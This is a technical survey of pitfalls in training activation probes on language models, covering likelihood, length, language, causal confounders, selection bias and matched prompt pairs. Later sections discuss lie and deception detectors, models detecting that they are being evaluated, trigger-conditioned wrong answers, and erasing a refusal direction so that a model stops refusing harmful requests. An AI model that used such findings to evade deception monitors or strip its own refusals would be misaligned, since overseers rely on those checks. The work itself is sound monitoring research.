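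One such association comes from who wrote the text. Suppose that at some point in a sentence, a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. The average log-probability of the chosen token depends on how it was chosen:

| Who chooses the token | Share of A | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, sampling from its probabilities | 90% | −0.33 |
| The model, always taking the likeliest token | 100% | −0.11 |
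| A writer who uses A and B equally often | 50% | −1.20 |

A model's own samples are usually more likely under that model than text by someone else, because the model samples likely tokens more often. But a writer who always chose A would score −0.11, which is higher than the model's random samples.

In a prefilled answer, a researcher supplies the first words, often ones the model would rarely choose, and the model writes the rest. If five supplied tokens have an average log-probability of −4 and the next 45 average −0.5, the whole answer averages −0.85. If the model writes 495 tokens instead of 45, at the same average, the whole answer averages −0.54. The difference in average log-probability between a prefilled answer and an ordinary one therefore shrinks as the answer gets longer. It also depends on the prompt, since an instruction to answer falsely makes a false answer more likely.

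### A model's own outputs and supplied text

Researchers often have to take positive and negative examples from different sources. A model trained to refuse harmful requests writes few harmful answers, so researchers may get those from another model, from people or by prefilling, while the harmless answers are the model's own. A probe could then separate the two groups by detecting text that the model was unlikely to write.

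*LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models have learned from their training data, has the reverse arrangement. It pairs the correct answer to each question with an incorrect answer sampled from the model, or with another of the answer choices if the model produced no incorrect answer. Most of the incorrect answers may therefore be text that the model was fairly likely to write, while the correct answers need not be, so a probe could lower its training loss by learning which answers came from the model. The paper then uses the probe's average score on correct answers as a measure of knowledge, but this score could be high because the probe detects that the model didn't write those answers. If the answers are only a few words long, those from the model may look much like the correct ones, which would reduce the problem.

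Training a probe on a model's own text might also improve it by making the training data more like the text the probe will monitor. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tested a related idea with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Part of their training is predicting the tokens before or after a given activation. Replacing the web text used for this task with chains of thought written by the model under study raised the average benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274, with three training runs for each type of text.

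This is only indirect evidence about probes. An oracle is far more complex than a linear classifier, and the replacement changed the kind of text as well as its author. A cleaner test would use correct and incorrect answers to the same questions from both the model and an outside writer. A researcher could then train one probe on the model's answers and another on the outside writer's, and test both probes on all the answers.

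### Separating language from likelihood

To separate language from likelihood, researchers can change one while keeping the other nearly constant. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this with probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They altered the statements in several ways, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. On a set of simple true and false statements, with Llama 3.1 8B and a small neural network as the probe, the changes had these effects:

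| Change to the statements | Language | Perplexity | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, stray punctuation or unusual word order | Same | Rises | Falls as perplexity rises |
| Translation into French or Spanish | Different | About the same | Falls |
| Negation | Same | About the same | About the same |

Perplexity was a reasonable measure of how familiar the text was, since for a model with public training data it was closely related to how often the statements' phrases appeared in that data. The first row suggests that unfamiliar text makes truth harder to read from the activations, even in English. The second row shows that changing the language can have the same effect when perplexity stays nearly constant.

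*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) evaluated 12 models on a test of common misconceptions, professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The truthfulness of the answers differed less between languages than the researchers had expected, so the lower AUROC after translation doesn't necessarily mean that models are much less truthful in other languages.

Comparing perplexity between languages can also mislead, because tokenizers split some languages into much smaller pieces. Suppose a word and its translation both have a total log-probability of −6. If the tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and its translation into eight, their means per token are −3 and −0.75. The translation then looks much more likely, although the model assigns both the same probability. Comparing the total log-probability as well as the mean is therefore safer for translations of the same sentence.

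### Whether truth probes track truth or plausibility

Likelihood is a particular problem for truth probes because true statements are often more likely than false ones. "Paris is in France" appears more often in training text than "Paris is in Japan". A probe could distinguish the two by detecting likely or plausible-sounding text, even if the model has no separate representation of truth.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) influentially argued that models represent truth. They used short, uncontroversial statements and found directions in model activations that separated true statements from false ones and transferred between topics, including to negated statements. Negation is a useful control because it can reverse the usual association between truth and likelihood. After "Paris is not in", a model may still give "France" a high probability, even though that word makes the sentence false.

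*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether statements in the same datasets were true from their words and short phrases. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did little better than guessing. One classifier, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, got every answer wrong when tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. It had presumably learned that a statement is true if it begins with a large number. Marks and Tegmark's probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right only 7% of the time in this test, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

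Likelihood might explain a probe's success even when wording doesn't predict the label. A classifier based on word counts can't capture that Paris belongs with France and not with Japan, but a language model's probabilities do reflect this. To rule out likelihood, researchers have to measure the probabilities that the model itself assigns.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the probabilities that two older models gave to possible answers. On GPT-J, the probe was right on 88.6% of science questions and the model's probabilities on 84.1%. For factual claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%, and on a third set of questions they differed by less than a percentage point. Combining both methods improved accuracy in four of six cases, so the probes were not simply reproducing the output probabilities. However, the probes had an advantage because they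 were trained on labelled answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on such answers too, its own probabilities were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) review other reasons to doubt truth probes. Some early probes correlated with sentence length and word frequency, and some failed on negated statements. A probe might also detect what people commonly believe instead of what is true, since the two usually agree on simple facts. They then tested whether probes respond correctly to context. Putting a relevant statement first generally changed a probe's scores, as it should. But unrelated statements and random characters often changed them too, even though they don't affect whether the next statement is true.

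It is still unclear whether truth probes partly track likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied truth probes to models playing people from the past. It acknowledges that the probes may track coherence or likelihood, especially for plausible falsehoods that people of the period believed. It also trained a probe to separate these beliefs from claims that were false even by the standards of the time, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe does not simply detect what sounds plausible in a given period, but likelihood in general could still contribute to its score.

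Haller and colleagues' results are also inconclusive. If a truth probe measured only likelihood, typos would lower the scores of true and false statements alike, which need not change the AUROC. The AUROC fell because the two groups became harder to separate, which could happen because garbled statements are harder to understand. A better test would make false statements likely and true ones unlikely during training, then check whether the probe still works.

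### Grammar as a test of the likelihood explanation

Researchers have run this kind of test on grammar. Grammatical sentences tend to be more likely than ungrammatical ones, but a grammatical sentence about an odd event may be less likely than "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake.

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and used it as a probe. They then repeated this with grammatical training examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20%. They tested the probe on sentences covering a grammatical rule it had not been trained on.

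Suppose grammaticality adds a vector g to an activation, and high probability adds a vector u. Training a probe on ordinary data gives a direction of roughly g + cu, where c depends on how strongly grammaticality and probability are associated. Training a second probe with the association reversed gives roughly g − cu. If g were negligible, the second probe would favour improbable sentences and do worse than chance, since grammatical test sentences are usually more probable.

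Accuracy hardly changed. The largest loss in any of the 25 models was 3.19 percentage points, and some models gained up to 6.12 points. Selecting sentences to strengthen the association also lowered accuracy in some models, by up to 2.61 points, so an unusual selection of sentences may have caused part of the loss. Only the smallest models lost many of their successful probes.

The probes were fairly weak to begin with. In the five models with the strongest results, they averaged about 67% accuracy in English, compared with 50% for guessing. A loss of three points is therefore a noticeable share of the signal, but far less than we would expect if likelihood were the main explanation. Li and Kim also subtracted directions for truth and plausibility from the grammar direction, which had little effect on accuracy.

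Wang, Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On three English tests of grammar, correlations between the probes' scores and mean log-probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.47. The probes were better than log-probability at detecting bad grammar but worse at detecting implausible events, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly measured likelihood. The same models' activations predicted log-probability fairly well, so the probes could have used likelihood, but they relied mostly on something else.

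Both studies also tested other languages. Li and Kim applied probes trained on English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in the five strongest models. In the two Llama models, almost as many of these probes succeeded as probes trained in the test language. Far fewer succeeded in Qwen3 4B and OLMo 7B. Li and Kim link the Llama result to training on many languages, but Qwen3 also had such training, so this can't be the whole explanation. Probes trained within each language worked in all five models, averaging about 61% accuracy. The models represented grammar in these languages, but not always along the same direction as in English.

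Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. On Gemma 2 9B, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.65 for Russian to 0.83 for Swedish, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for log-probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, perhaps because the models were trained on much more English.

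## Deciding which variables to hold fixed

Length, format, language and likelihood can all produce a false signal. Researchers can hold these variables fixed by comparing only examples with the same value or by adjusting for the variable with regression, but holding the wrong variable fixed can hide a real signal or create a false one. Which variables to hold fixed depends on what causes what, and on whether the researcher wants a working detector or evidence about what the model represents.

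### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some internal state of a model, measured with a probe, leads to harmful answers.

A confounder influences both the activations and the outcome, as prompt format can. Writing a request as a scene in a play changes the activations and may also make the model more likely to comply. If it does, a probe that detects the play format will predict harmful answers even if the state the probe is named after has no effect. Holding the format fixed removes this misleading correlation.

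A mediator is a variable through which the state affects the outcome. Response length may be one, because a model about to comply with a dangerous request tends to write a long answer, and a long answer has more room for harmful detail. Comparing only answers of equal length would remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

A collider is a shared effect of two other variables. Refusal is one example, because harmful intent and alarming words can both make a model refuse a prompt. A collider causes no bias if the researcher lets it vary, but holding it fixed can make its causes look related when they are not.

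Statistics alone cannot distinguish the three. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, demonstrate this with invented datasets. In each one, Y rises by an average of 1 when X rises by 1, and X has a correlation of 0.7 with a third variable, Z. Only the role of Z differs:

| Role of Z | Estimated effect of X, ignoring Z | Estimated effect, adjusting for Z | True effect |
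|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

Adjusting for the confounder lowers the estimate by about as much as adjusting for the collider, but only the confounder adjustment is correct. Adjusting for the mediator gives zero, which is the correct estimate of how much X affects Y other than through Z, but not of X's total effect on Y.

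### Over-adjusting for response length

Adjusting for a mediator can make a useful probe look worthless. In this invented example, some internal state is present for 100 prompts and absent for another 100:

| State | Long answers | Of which harmful | Short answers | Of which harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 90 | 72 | 10 | 1 |
| Absent | 10 | 8 | 90 | 9 |

When the state is present, 73 of 100 answers are harmful, compared with 17 of 100 when it is absent. A probe that detects the state perfectly therefore predicts harm with an AUROC of 0.78. But 80% of long answers and 10% of short ones are harmful whether or not the state is present, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5 within each length group.

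If the state causes the long answers, it leads to 56 more harmful answers per 100 prompts, and a researcher who holds length fixed will miss all of them, a mistake called over-adjustment. But the counts could be the same if some users had asked for long answers and the state only reflected that request. Length would then be a confounder, and the adjusted result would be correct.

Researchers can also over-adjust indirectly, because adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020, *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*). For example, adjusting for the number of paragraphs in a response partly adjusts for its length.

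Sometimes the aim is to remove a mediator's effect. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers is better, and the judge tends to favour longer ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call length an "undesirable mediator" in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a logistic regression that included the difference in length between the answers, then set that difference to zero. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with rankings based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement was fairly weak (p = 0.07).

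Adjusting for a variable also requires examples that overlap on it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) questions the length-corrected AlpacaEval score for a model whose answers had become 1,883 characters longer on average after further training. If few of the model's answers are as short as the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how well the model would do at that length. The problem can be even worse for dataset source, because no adjustment can separate source from harm when the two coincide perfectly.

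### How selecting examples creates correlations

Researchers often discard examples before training a probe, such as prompts the model refused or questions it answered wrongly. This holds the filtered variable fixed, which can produce selection bias if that variable is a collider. *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of professional footballers. Attacking and defending skill may be unrelated in general, but a player can turn professional by excelling at either one, so among professionals the best attackers tend to be worse defenders.

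The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose half of 400 prompts are harmful, and alarming words appear in half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. A model refuses 90% of prompts with both properties, 50% with only one, and 10% with neither.

| Prompt | All prompts | Prompts the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful, plain words | 100 | 50 |
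| Harmless, alarming words | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless, plain words | 100 | 90 |

In the full set, half of the prompts with alarming words are harmful, and so are half of those with plain words. Among the answered prompts, 17% of those with alarming words are harmful (10 of 60), compared with 36% of those with plain words (50 of 140). A probe for harmful requests trained on the answered prompts could therefore learn to treat plain wording as a sign of harm. Using plain wording as the score gives an AUROC of 0.60 on the answered prompts and 0.50 on the full set.

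The size of the bias depends on how the two causes combine. If s is the share of prompts answered in each group, selection multiplies the odds ratio between harm and alarming words by

(s with both × s with neither) / (s with harm only × s with alarming words only)

Here the factor is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36, where 1 would mean no change. If alarming words halved the answer rate for harmful and harmless prompts alike, the factor would be 1 and selection would create no correlation. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, warn that researchers often expect selection to make a sample less representative but to have little effect on the associations within it.

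Selection can also discard the difference a study is looking for. Audits of bias in language models often drop refusals before scoring the answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined this step in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, using prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Of the three models they tested, only Llama 3.1 8B refused. In one dataset, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping these refusals left 17 answers about North Koreans and 40 about Americans, and removed the gap in refusals from the audit.

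Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because the more discriminating scoring tools mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers. The same practice would help in probe studies. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether rewording an instruction changes an AI judge's verdict, records refusals separately from unreadable output. If the rewording causes some refusals, comparing only the answered items would leave out part of its effect.

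Keeping only the examples a model answers correctly makes the true label and the model's verdict coincide. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model correctly classified as spam or not spam, because they wanted the probe to detect a property of the model and not factual accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 80% of spam and 80% of ordinary email correctly. A probe that reads the model's verdict perfectly would separate spam from ordinary email with an AUROC of 0.80 on all emails and 1 on the filtered ones. The filtered AUROC fairly measures how well the probe reads the verdict, but it overstates how well the probe would sort incoming email.

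Filtering examples can make dataset source a cue again. In Kumar's data, lies failed especially often on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where only 32% to 49% succeeded. Dropping the failed lies but keeping every honest answer would make MMLU questions rarer among the lies, so a probe could use the multiple-choice format to help identify honest answers. Also dropping the honest answer to each question whose lie failed would restore the balance.

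In brain imaging, excluding people who move too much may cause selection bias too. Bridgeford and colleagues argue that brain connectivity and symptoms of conditions such as ADHD both influence head motion. Excluding restless children could then distort the relationship between connectivity and symptoms among the children who remain.

### The timing rule

Holding fixed only variables whose values are set before the activation avoids some mistakes. A cause comes before its effects, so such a variable cannot be a mediator between the activation and the outcome, or an effect of either. When researchers don't know the causes in detail, D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues advise them to adjust only for variables that come before the suspected cause.

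For a probe that uses the last token of the prompt, the prompt's length, format, language and source are already set, so a researcher can normally adjust for them. The response's final length, likelihood and correctness, and whether the model refuses, all come later, so a researcher needs a causal argument before adjusting for them. If the probe uses the 200th token of the response, the text up to that point is set but the final length is not.

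It is hard to decide whether to hold final length fixed, because models may partly plan it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict response length from the prompt's activations, before the model had written anything. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths, even on prompts from another dataset. Adjusting for final length could therefore remove part of the state that a harm probe is meant to detect. However, the correlation does not show that the activations cause the length, since a request for an essay would produce both a distinctive activation and a long answer.

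Researchers could test whether length is a mediator by pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether answers become longer, then limiting the length to see whether fewer answers are harmful. If both happen, length is probably a mediator.

A variable's role can change from one measurement to another. *LARFT* (2026) probes for length at both the first and the last generated token, treating the first as a test of planning and the last as a test of counting. When a probe pools over a finished answer, the length is already fixed and can affect both the score and the label, as Santilli and colleagues found for labels based on word overlap. Length may therefore be a confounder for a probe that pools over the answer and a mediator for one that uses only the prompt.

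The timing rule has exceptions. Suppose the curators of a dataset accept prompts that either have an unusual format or are hard for models to refuse. Within that dataset, prompts with an ordinary format will tend to be the hard ones, so format will predict harmful answers even if the two are unrelated elsewhere. A prompt's source dataset is determined before the activation, yet holding it fixed creates this correlation. Statisticians call this M-bias. In D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues' example, it shifts an estimate from the correct value of 1 to 0.88, and they cite several researchers who consider the pure form very rare in practice.

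### A detector and a claim about deception

A deployed detector may use any cue that will stay reliable. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a deception detector with any signal at all could be useful, for example to flag suspicious reasoning during safety tests. If harmful answers are longer in the traffic a company monitors, adjusting for length makes the detector less accurate without making users safer.

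But a cue may stop being reliable, as happened with the Gemini probes on long prompts, and attackers can change the length or format of a request. A developer therefore needs to test the detector under the changes that are likely in use.

A claim that a model represents deception needs stricter evidence than a cue that predicts deception well in one dataset but also appears in honest text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers came from the character and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so the system prompt alone predicted the label. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character's prompt.

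They also separated truth from obedience. In one example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. These are some of the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Truth against obedience |
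|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes fell below chance when the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. The third was trained on replies to identical prompts and was hardly affected, but it still ranked obedient false answers above disobedient true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row to avoid these cues, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its result with the same system prompt is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters.

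Obedience does not explain every failure. A true answer also goes against the character's prompt, yet the third probe handled those answers well. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on similar tests for likelihood and for a character's beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when the system prompt was the same, so some other confounder was probably responsible.

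Even a probe that detects false statements under all these conditions may not detect deception. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only be reacting to the name, without trying to mislead the user. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, including what the user seems to believe, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

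Which variables to hold fixed also depends on how deception is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement by a character the model is playing as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, so their probe should flag it. Smith and colleagues consider it unclear whether role-play is strategic deception, so a test of their concept would need to include role-play without intent to deceive among its negative examples.

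Over-adjustment can undermine a scientific claim as well as a detector. If a model represents deception partly as breaking a rule, removing everything related to obedience from its activations would also remove part of the deception signal. Von Klinski and colleagues instead added examples in which truth and obedience conflict, which discourages the probe from relying on obedience while leaving the activations unchanged.

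## Matched prompts

Researchers can often hold nuisance variables fixed in the text itself by writing two prompts that differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible. As in brain imaging, matching means they don't have to model a nuisance variable's effects. But it controls only the variables they thought of, and changing one property nearly always changes something else too.

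### Building and checking a pair

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents an intention to mislead someone, and writes this harmless pair:

- Help me repair the broken window before my landlord visits.
- Help me hide the broken window before my landlord visits.

Both prompts are English commands in the same register, or style of language for a situation. The changed word is in the same place, and the chat template and system prompt are the same. The punctuation also has to match. Llorente-Saguer (2026) notes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every harmful AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the harmless Alpaca prompts. The full stop alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt.

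The researcher then counts tokens with the model's own tokenizer. "Repair" and "hide" are probably one token each, but a tokenizer might split "conceal" in two, which would shift every later token by one position. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of how models handle redefined words, used words that were single tokens in each model's tokenizer where possible, and otherwise included the difference in token count in its regression.

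Printing the tokens can reveal errors that affect both prompts. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found that a pipeline had added the start token twice on Mistral 7B, where the probe's AUROC was only 0.534. Fixing this changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer. It is also useful to compare the activations for "Help me", which should be the same in both prompts, apart from rounding, because these words come before the changed one.

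Finally, the researcher compares the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two prompts. With one token per word and one for the full stop, the results might look like this (the log-probabilities are invented):

| Check | "Repair" version | "Hide" version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 11 | 11 |
| Position of the changed word | 3 | 3 |
| Log-probability of the changed word | −4 | −7 |
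| Total for the other ten tokens | −26 | −28 |
| Mean per token | −2.73 | −3.18 |

The "hide" version is less likely, and changing the verb may not fix this if requests to mislead are rarer. The researcher can instead add pairs in which the request to mislead is more likely. For example, "Help me hide the birthday present" is probably more likely than "Help me repair the birthday present". Li and Kim used a similar reversal to test their grammar probes.

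Even with equal log-probabilities, the prompts would differ in more than intention. One is a request for advice about glass and the other perhaps about curtains, and the answers may differ in length. With a single pair, the researcher can't separate these differences from the intention to mislead, so they need many pairs with different verbs and topics.

Checking many pairs by hand is slow. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check that paired word-association lists share a subject, are balanced in difficulty and style, and don't mention the target words directly. A model judge can detect a change of subject that a token count would miss, but it judges whether two styles are balanced without measuring them.

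Researchers can also match whole datasets without forming pairs. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was worst at distinguishing from harmless ones. This makes vocabulary less informative about whether a prompt is harmful, but it also selects harmful prompts with unusual wording.

### Keeping pairs together when splitting the data

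Both members of a pair must go into the same set, either training or test. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of individual prompts to training, about 80% of the test prompts will have their partner in the training set. The partner has almost the same text but the opposite label, so a probe that has memorised the topic will tend to get the test prompt wrong.

Yen's probe was meant to detect conflicts between a text and the model's knowledge. With a random split, its accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, far below chance, but keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes the same problem in a probe that predicts which of two replies people preferred. In that study, 74% of test replies had their partner in the training set, and the probe tended to give them the partner's label.

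Near-copies with the same label usually make a probe look better than it is. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found AUROCs close to 1 even in a control designed to contain no useful signal, because duplicate activations were in both the training and test data. Grouping the duplicates removed the leak. But grouping changed AUROC by at most 0.003 on five models in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes for reasoning errors.

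### Paired differences and within-pair ranking

For pair i, the paired difference is

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the prompt with the property and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for its partner. The average of these differences is the same as the ordinary difference of means, so the subtraction itself doesn't improve the direction. The improvement comes from writing matched prompts, whose shared features cancel.

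Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Projecting dᵢ onto a direction learned from other pairs gives the difference between the two prompts' scores. If the scores in each group have standard deviation σ and the scores within a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of this difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, a researcher needs a tenth as many pairs to estimate the average difference with the same precision as with unrelated prompts.

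Within-pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the prompt with the property scores higher, with ties counting as half. It can differ greatly from AUROC, as in this invented example:

| Topic | Score, misleading version | Score, honest version |
|---|---|---|
| Broken window | 2 | 1 |
| Late homework | 5 | 4 |
| Unpaid bill | 8 | 7 |

The misleading version scores higher in all three pairs, so within-pair ranking accuracy is 100%. But AUROC is 0.67, because six of the nine possible comparisons are right. Changing the property reliably raises the score, but changing the topic moves it further. A monitor receives each prompt without its partner, so perfect within-pair ranking doesn't show that the monitor would work.

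Very close matching can make within-pair ranking too easy. If every dᵢ is nearly the same vector a, any direction with a positive projection onto a will rank almost every pair correctly. About half of all random directions meet this condition, so a researcher should compare the probe with random directions.

Yen made this comparison on claims that a model had extracted from biographies containing an altered year. The model had restored the true year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62, always under the same instruction. At the last layer, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. But the middle 95% of AUROCs for random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of generating them.

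### Crossing the property with a nuisance variable

Matching holds a nuisance variable fixed, but it doesn't show how the probe responds when that variable changes. A two-by-two design varies both, so each item has four versions, called a quadruplet. Suppose a probe for misleading intent gives these average scores:

| | Command | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 9 | 3 |
| Honest | 8 | 2 |

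The main effect of the property is its average effect over the two registers, and the main effect of register is its average effect over the two kinds of content. The interaction shows whether the property has a different effect in commands than in statements:

property effect = ½ × [(9 − 8) + (3 − 2)] = 1

register effect = ½ × [(9 − 3) + (8 − 2)] = 6

interaction = (9 − 8) − (3 − 2) = 0

This probe detects misleading intent in both registers, but register changes its score six times as much. If misleading statements scored 2 instead of 3, the property effect would be 0.5 and the interaction would be 1. The probe would then respond to misleading intent only in commands, which the average effect alone would not show.

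*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used prompts covering every combination of purpose (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or casual). A probe trained on the usual contrast, between evaluations in benchmark format and ordinary requests in casual format, classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluations after DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them in benchmark format. Training on all four combinations reduced this to 7.2%.

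The improvement doesn't show that the new probe detects evaluation, because the design did not use quadruplets. The casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from a separate dialogue dataset, while the casual ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources and DeepSeek's writing style. Using the same items in all four versions would have made this harder.

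### Register and the refusal direction

In 2024 researchers found that a single direction controlled refusal in each of several chat models. Erasing it stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves more than one direction.

A separate experiment tested whether a refusal direction responds to harmful content or to register. It used 20 quadruplets and nine models, from 82 million to 8 billion parameters. In one quadruplet, the commands ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements describe bombs or candles. The experimenter projected all 80 prompts onto the direction and measured each factor's effect with partial η²:

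partial η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

| Factor | Average partial η² | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Register | 0.638 | 9 of 9 |
| Content | 0.083 | 5 of 9 |
| Interaction | 0.002 | 0 of 9 |

Register had about eight times the effect of content by this measure. In 77% of the quadruplets, the neutral version scored higher than the harmful one.

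The factor of eight compares shares of variation, which depend on squared differences between scores. Since η²/(1 − η²) is proportional to the squared difference, register moved the average score about √(1.76/0.09) ≈ 4.4 times as far as content did. This ratio is approximate because the table averages over models, but the gap is still large. Testing nine models doesn't make up for having only 20 quadruplets, because all nine received the same prompts.

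The prompts also favored register over content. The experimenter averaged activations over all tokens. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" differs from the candle version only in the last word, so the activations for the first eight words are identical. If each word is one token and no template tokens follow, averaging divides the effect of content by nine. Changing the command to a statement alters nearly every token. It also removes the request, so it may change how harmful the prompt is as well as its register.

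To find the direction, the experimenter subtracted the activations within each of 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. The 2024 researchers instead compared activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last token, and checked that their direction affected refusal. The register result may therefore not apply to their direction.

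The experimenter then built a second direction from harmful and neutral commands in the same register. The partial η² was still 0.613 for register and only 0.006 for content. But standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is what the harmful prompts have in common. If the experimenter used the standard method, this step removed much of the signal the direction was supposed to capture. Keeping register constant in the training data also does not make a direction insensitive to register.

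Register had little effect in two other experiments, which defined it differently. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, the probe classified almost none of the casual requests as evaluations, even after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the structure and register of messages to struggling models. Changing only the register left emotion probe scores near their baseline, while changing only the structure altered most of them.

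### A harmless paraphrase as a baseline

Any rewording changes activations, so a difference between a harmful prompt and a harmless one needs something to compare it with. Hoffend (2025) added a third prompt, a harmless paraphrase of the harmless one, and calculated

net distance = D(base, harmful version) − D(base, paraphrase)

where D is the cosine distance between two activations, or 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. A positive result means that the harmful version moved the activation further than the paraphrase did. Across 300 sets of three prompts on Llama 3.1 70B, the average net distance was 0.156.

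However, the two rewordings differed greatly in size. In one example, the base prompt asks how to make a loud bang for a theatre production. The paraphrase changes two of its 15 words, while the harmful version has 21 words and describes a different device. A larger rewrite would probably move the activation further even if it were harmless. Hoffend acknowledges that some prompts also differ in length and specificity.

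*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why the size of a rewording matters, using a model's answers instead of its activations. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. In a set of patient descriptions, paraphrases that changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5% raised the share of changed answers to one question from 6% to 14%.

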